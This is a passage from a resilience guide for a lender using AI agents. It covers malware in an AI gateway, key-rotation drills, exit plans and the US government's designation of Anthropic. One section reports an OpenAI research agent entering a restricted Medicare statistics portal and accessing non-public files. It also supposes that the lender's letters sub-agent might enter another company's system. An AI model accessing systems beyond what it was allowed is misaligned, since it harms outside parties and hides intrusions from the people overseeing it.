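Uninstalling the gateway stops its code on that machine, but a thief who has copied the Provider A key can still use it from anywhere. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, would not remove this risk, and told them to replace exposed secrets before deleting anything. Deleting first could also erase the lender's only list of the secrets it needs to replace.

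Malware can also leave files behind. LiteLLM told users to search separately for the startup file that version 1.82.8 added, and to investigate the whole machine if they found it. Building a new machine from approved files is safer than trying to find everything an intruder changed.

An update is similarly limited because it replaces the malicious code but doesn't cancel access the attacker has already created. Someone who stole the gateway's master key could have issued new gateway keys, which would still work if the lender moved the old database to the new machine.

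### A timed drill for the gateway

All figures in this drill are assumptions that the lender should replace with its own measurements. The gateway installs a malicious release at 3 a.m., and staff hear about it at 9 a.m. The malware has read every secret on the machine and in its database. Two engineers, two loan-servicing employees and the head of loan servicing respond.

With one shared set, the lender has seven keys. The keys for Provider A, Provider B, the fallback model and the cloud account are each stored in three places: the gateway, the engineers' experiments and the daily tests. The gateway's master key and database password are each stored once. All four agents use the same gateway key, so it is stored four times. That makes 18 places to update.

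If each of the 18 places has its own key, a break-in at the gateway exposes ten of them: the gateway's six and the four agents' gateway keys. But the experiments and daily tests may load the same software package as the gateway. If they also installed the malicious release, all 18 keys are exposed.

One engineer spends 30 minutes confirming that the release ran, then an hour isolating and copying the machine while the other builds a clean gateway. They then replace the keys together. Creating and revoking a key takes 10 minutes, and updating and testing each place that uses it takes 15.

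| | Shared keys | Separate keys, gateway only | Separate keys, all exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys to replace | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| Places to update | 18 | 10 | 18 |
| Work on keys | 5 h 40 min | 4 h 10 min | 7 h 30 min |
| The same work, split between two engineers | 2 h 50 min | 2 h 5 min | 3 h 45 min |
| Time from 9 a.m. until the assistant restarts | 4 h 20 min | 3 h 35 min | 5 h 15 min |
| Total staff time, all five people | 16 h 25 min | 14 h 55 min | 18 h 15 min |

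The totals include two hours for notices and 6 hours 15 minutes for checking the agents' work. If requests arrive evenly, the assistant handled 75 between 3 and 9 a.m., and each takes five minutes to check.

Compared with shared keys, separate keys save only 45 minutes when the gateway alone is affected and add 55 minutes when everything is. Their main advantage is that the experiments and tests can keep running after a break-in at the gateway. Automation would save more time. If a program cut each update from 15 minutes to 3, the work on keys would take a little over two hours with either shared keys or ten separate ones.

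A rehearsal may also show that the steps need reordering. Here, a thief could use the two stolen provider keys until at least 10:30 a.m., so an engineer should revoke them before building the new gateway. The letters vendor must install its own new key, so if it takes a day to respond, letters stop for a day however quickly the lender works. At least two people should be able to revoke each key, because the breach may be discovered while staff are asleep, as LiteLLM's was in October.

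### When the news comes months late

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Vuksan reports that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of it from an email on 10 September, 84 days later. Services Australia was an outside party, not a customer using the agent.

The agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Albanese criticised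 OpenAI's response. Emails and texts also show delays and worries in Canberra (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

A 24-hour notice clause protects only a company that has a contract with the supplier. If a stranger's agent entered the lender's ledger, the lender would have to rely on its own monitoring, on any legal duty to report, or on the stranger's goodwill. It would also need old records to investigate. If it deleted access logs after 60 days and learned of the intrusion after 84, it would have no logs from the day it happened. The lender could keep short records of who connected, when and to what for a year, and still delete full prompts quickly to protect borrowers' privacy.

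The lender could also have to give notice itself. If the letters sub-agent entered another company's system, that company would need to know quickly so it could save its own logs. The lender should send a short warning as soon as it has good evidence of access, and follow up when its investigation ends.

### Losing a supplier without a breach

Suppliers can also disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with security.

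| Cause | Likely notice | What the lender does first |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Uses the fallback for simple questions and employees for hardship decisions |
| Retired model | Often weeks or months | Tests the successor while the old model still works |
| Changed terms or price | Whatever the contract requires | Compares the new terms with its saved copy and decides whether to leave |
| Supplier ends access or closes | Days, or none | Starts its exit plan |
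| Government action | Hours to months | Finds every product that contains the supplier's work |

One outage can affect several suppliers. In October 2025, a fault in one of Amazon's cloud regions disrupted many unrelated online services for much of a day.

A supplier's commercial decision can cut off access almost as suddenly as a breach. In June 2025 the chief executive of the coding tool Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. Suppliers usually give more warning before retiring a model, but they may notify only their direct customers. The lender may therefore not hear that the letters vendor's model is about to be retired unless the contract requires the vendor to pass the notice on.

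### The US government's designation of Anthropic

In February 2026, several US government agencies lost access to a model provider within hours. Anthropic allowed the Defense Department to use Claude for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with the company.

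The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how agencies responded. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An up-to-date inventory and exit plan would already have listed both. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Claude immediately. It restored access on 3 April after a court blocked the ban, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

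Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Latest known status | Designation blocked | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

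The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the department's systems. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

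The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the other designation during the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). In September its majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block uses the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

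CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the court's majority did not require a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought the law covered only deliberate, deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that a supplier could now count as a risk for enforcing ordinary licence terms. If CCIA is right, a buyer that vets only a supplier's security could miss this danger.

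Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October, according to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

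#### What contractors had to do

The department's formal instructions were narrower than Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. In a memo of 5 March, the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and told them to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defence companies. Clearinghouse adds that the department barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Huamani reports that the September ruling lets the department continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work.

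In the California case, government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department. They also said the designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, although the department could forbid this separately. Those statements concerned the section 3252 designation, which is now blocked, so contractors can't assume they apply to section 4713. Contractors should check the wording of each defence contract and ask the contracting officer about any use that remains unclear.

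Such a ban can also affect a company that has never bought from the banned supplier. If the letters vendor used Claude and the lender did defence work, the lender would have to find out whether the ban covered those letters.

### Writing an exit plan

An exit plan sets out how the lender would stop using a supplier and keep serving borrowers. The lender needs one for each supplier whose loss would stop payments, decisions or letters. Each plan should name the person who can decide to leave, the data to retrieve, the grants and keys to revoke, the replacement, and the date of the last rehearsal.

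The lender could replace the letters vendor with templates like those lenders used before they had sub-agents. If an employee can fill in a template in one minute, 300 letters a day would take five hours. The lender could sustain that for a few weeks while it chose another vendor, but only if someone had kept the templates up to date.

The lender should also store its own copies of the approved gateway, tool servers, skills and open-weight model, where their licences allow. That way, it can reinstall the e-mail server even if a volunteer deletes it from the public registry. Stored copies don't get security fixes, though, and they don't help against a legal ban. Agencies would have had to remove Claude even if it had run entirely on their own machines.

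### Testing a replacement before it is needed

The California court's order describes how the Defense Department and cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real work, then compare its behaviour with model baselines and human answers.

The lender could do the same with 300 past requests, after replacing names and other identifying details. Provider A's model and the candidate would each decide every case, using a test ledger that can't affect a real loan. If the models disagreed on 30 cases, an employee spending five minutes on each could settle them in two and a half hours. The employee should also check 30 cases on which the models agreed, because two models often make the same mistake.

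Engineers will probably have to adjust prompts and skills written for Provider A's model. They should then test the candidate on different cases, since the adjustments may work only for the first set. They also need to check that the candidate returns the right format, calls tools correctly and handles peak traffic. A new account may have a low request limit, which the lender should get raised before an emergency.

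### Whether a second provider is worth it

Provider B already supplies a small model, but the lender has no commercial replacement for the large one that handles hardship decisions. It could add a similar model from Provider C. If Provider A is unavailable 1% of the time, about 1,100 requests a year need another model or an employee. If Provider C also fails 1% of the time, independently, both would be down for only about 11 requests. But if half of Provider A's downtime came from outages at a cloud company that also hosts Provider C, both would be down for about 550.

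Adding Provider C would give the lender a 27th component and send borrowers' data to another company. At the illustrative 1% yearly risk per component, the chance of at least one compromise would rise from 23.0% to 23.8%. Testing would grow much more, because the lender would need at least two new sets of 300 cases, one with Provider A out and one with both A and B out. The full test plan would grow by 42%, from 1,440 runs to 2,040, even without testing any new mixed arrangements.

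For this lender, the best compromise is probably to sign a contract with Provider C and test its model, but send it no borrower data until Provider A has been unavailable for more than a few days. Employees and the open-weight fallback can cover short outages. A company whose decisions can't wait a day, or whose staff couldn't handle the volume, has a stronger case for using both providers all the time.

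A reserve provider can become outdated without anyone noticing, so the lender should run a few dozen invented cases through Provider C each month to check whether the key still works and whether the model's answers have changed. The lender should also ask which cloud company and underlying model Provider C uses. If Provider C resells Provider A's model, it offers little protection when Provider A withdraws.
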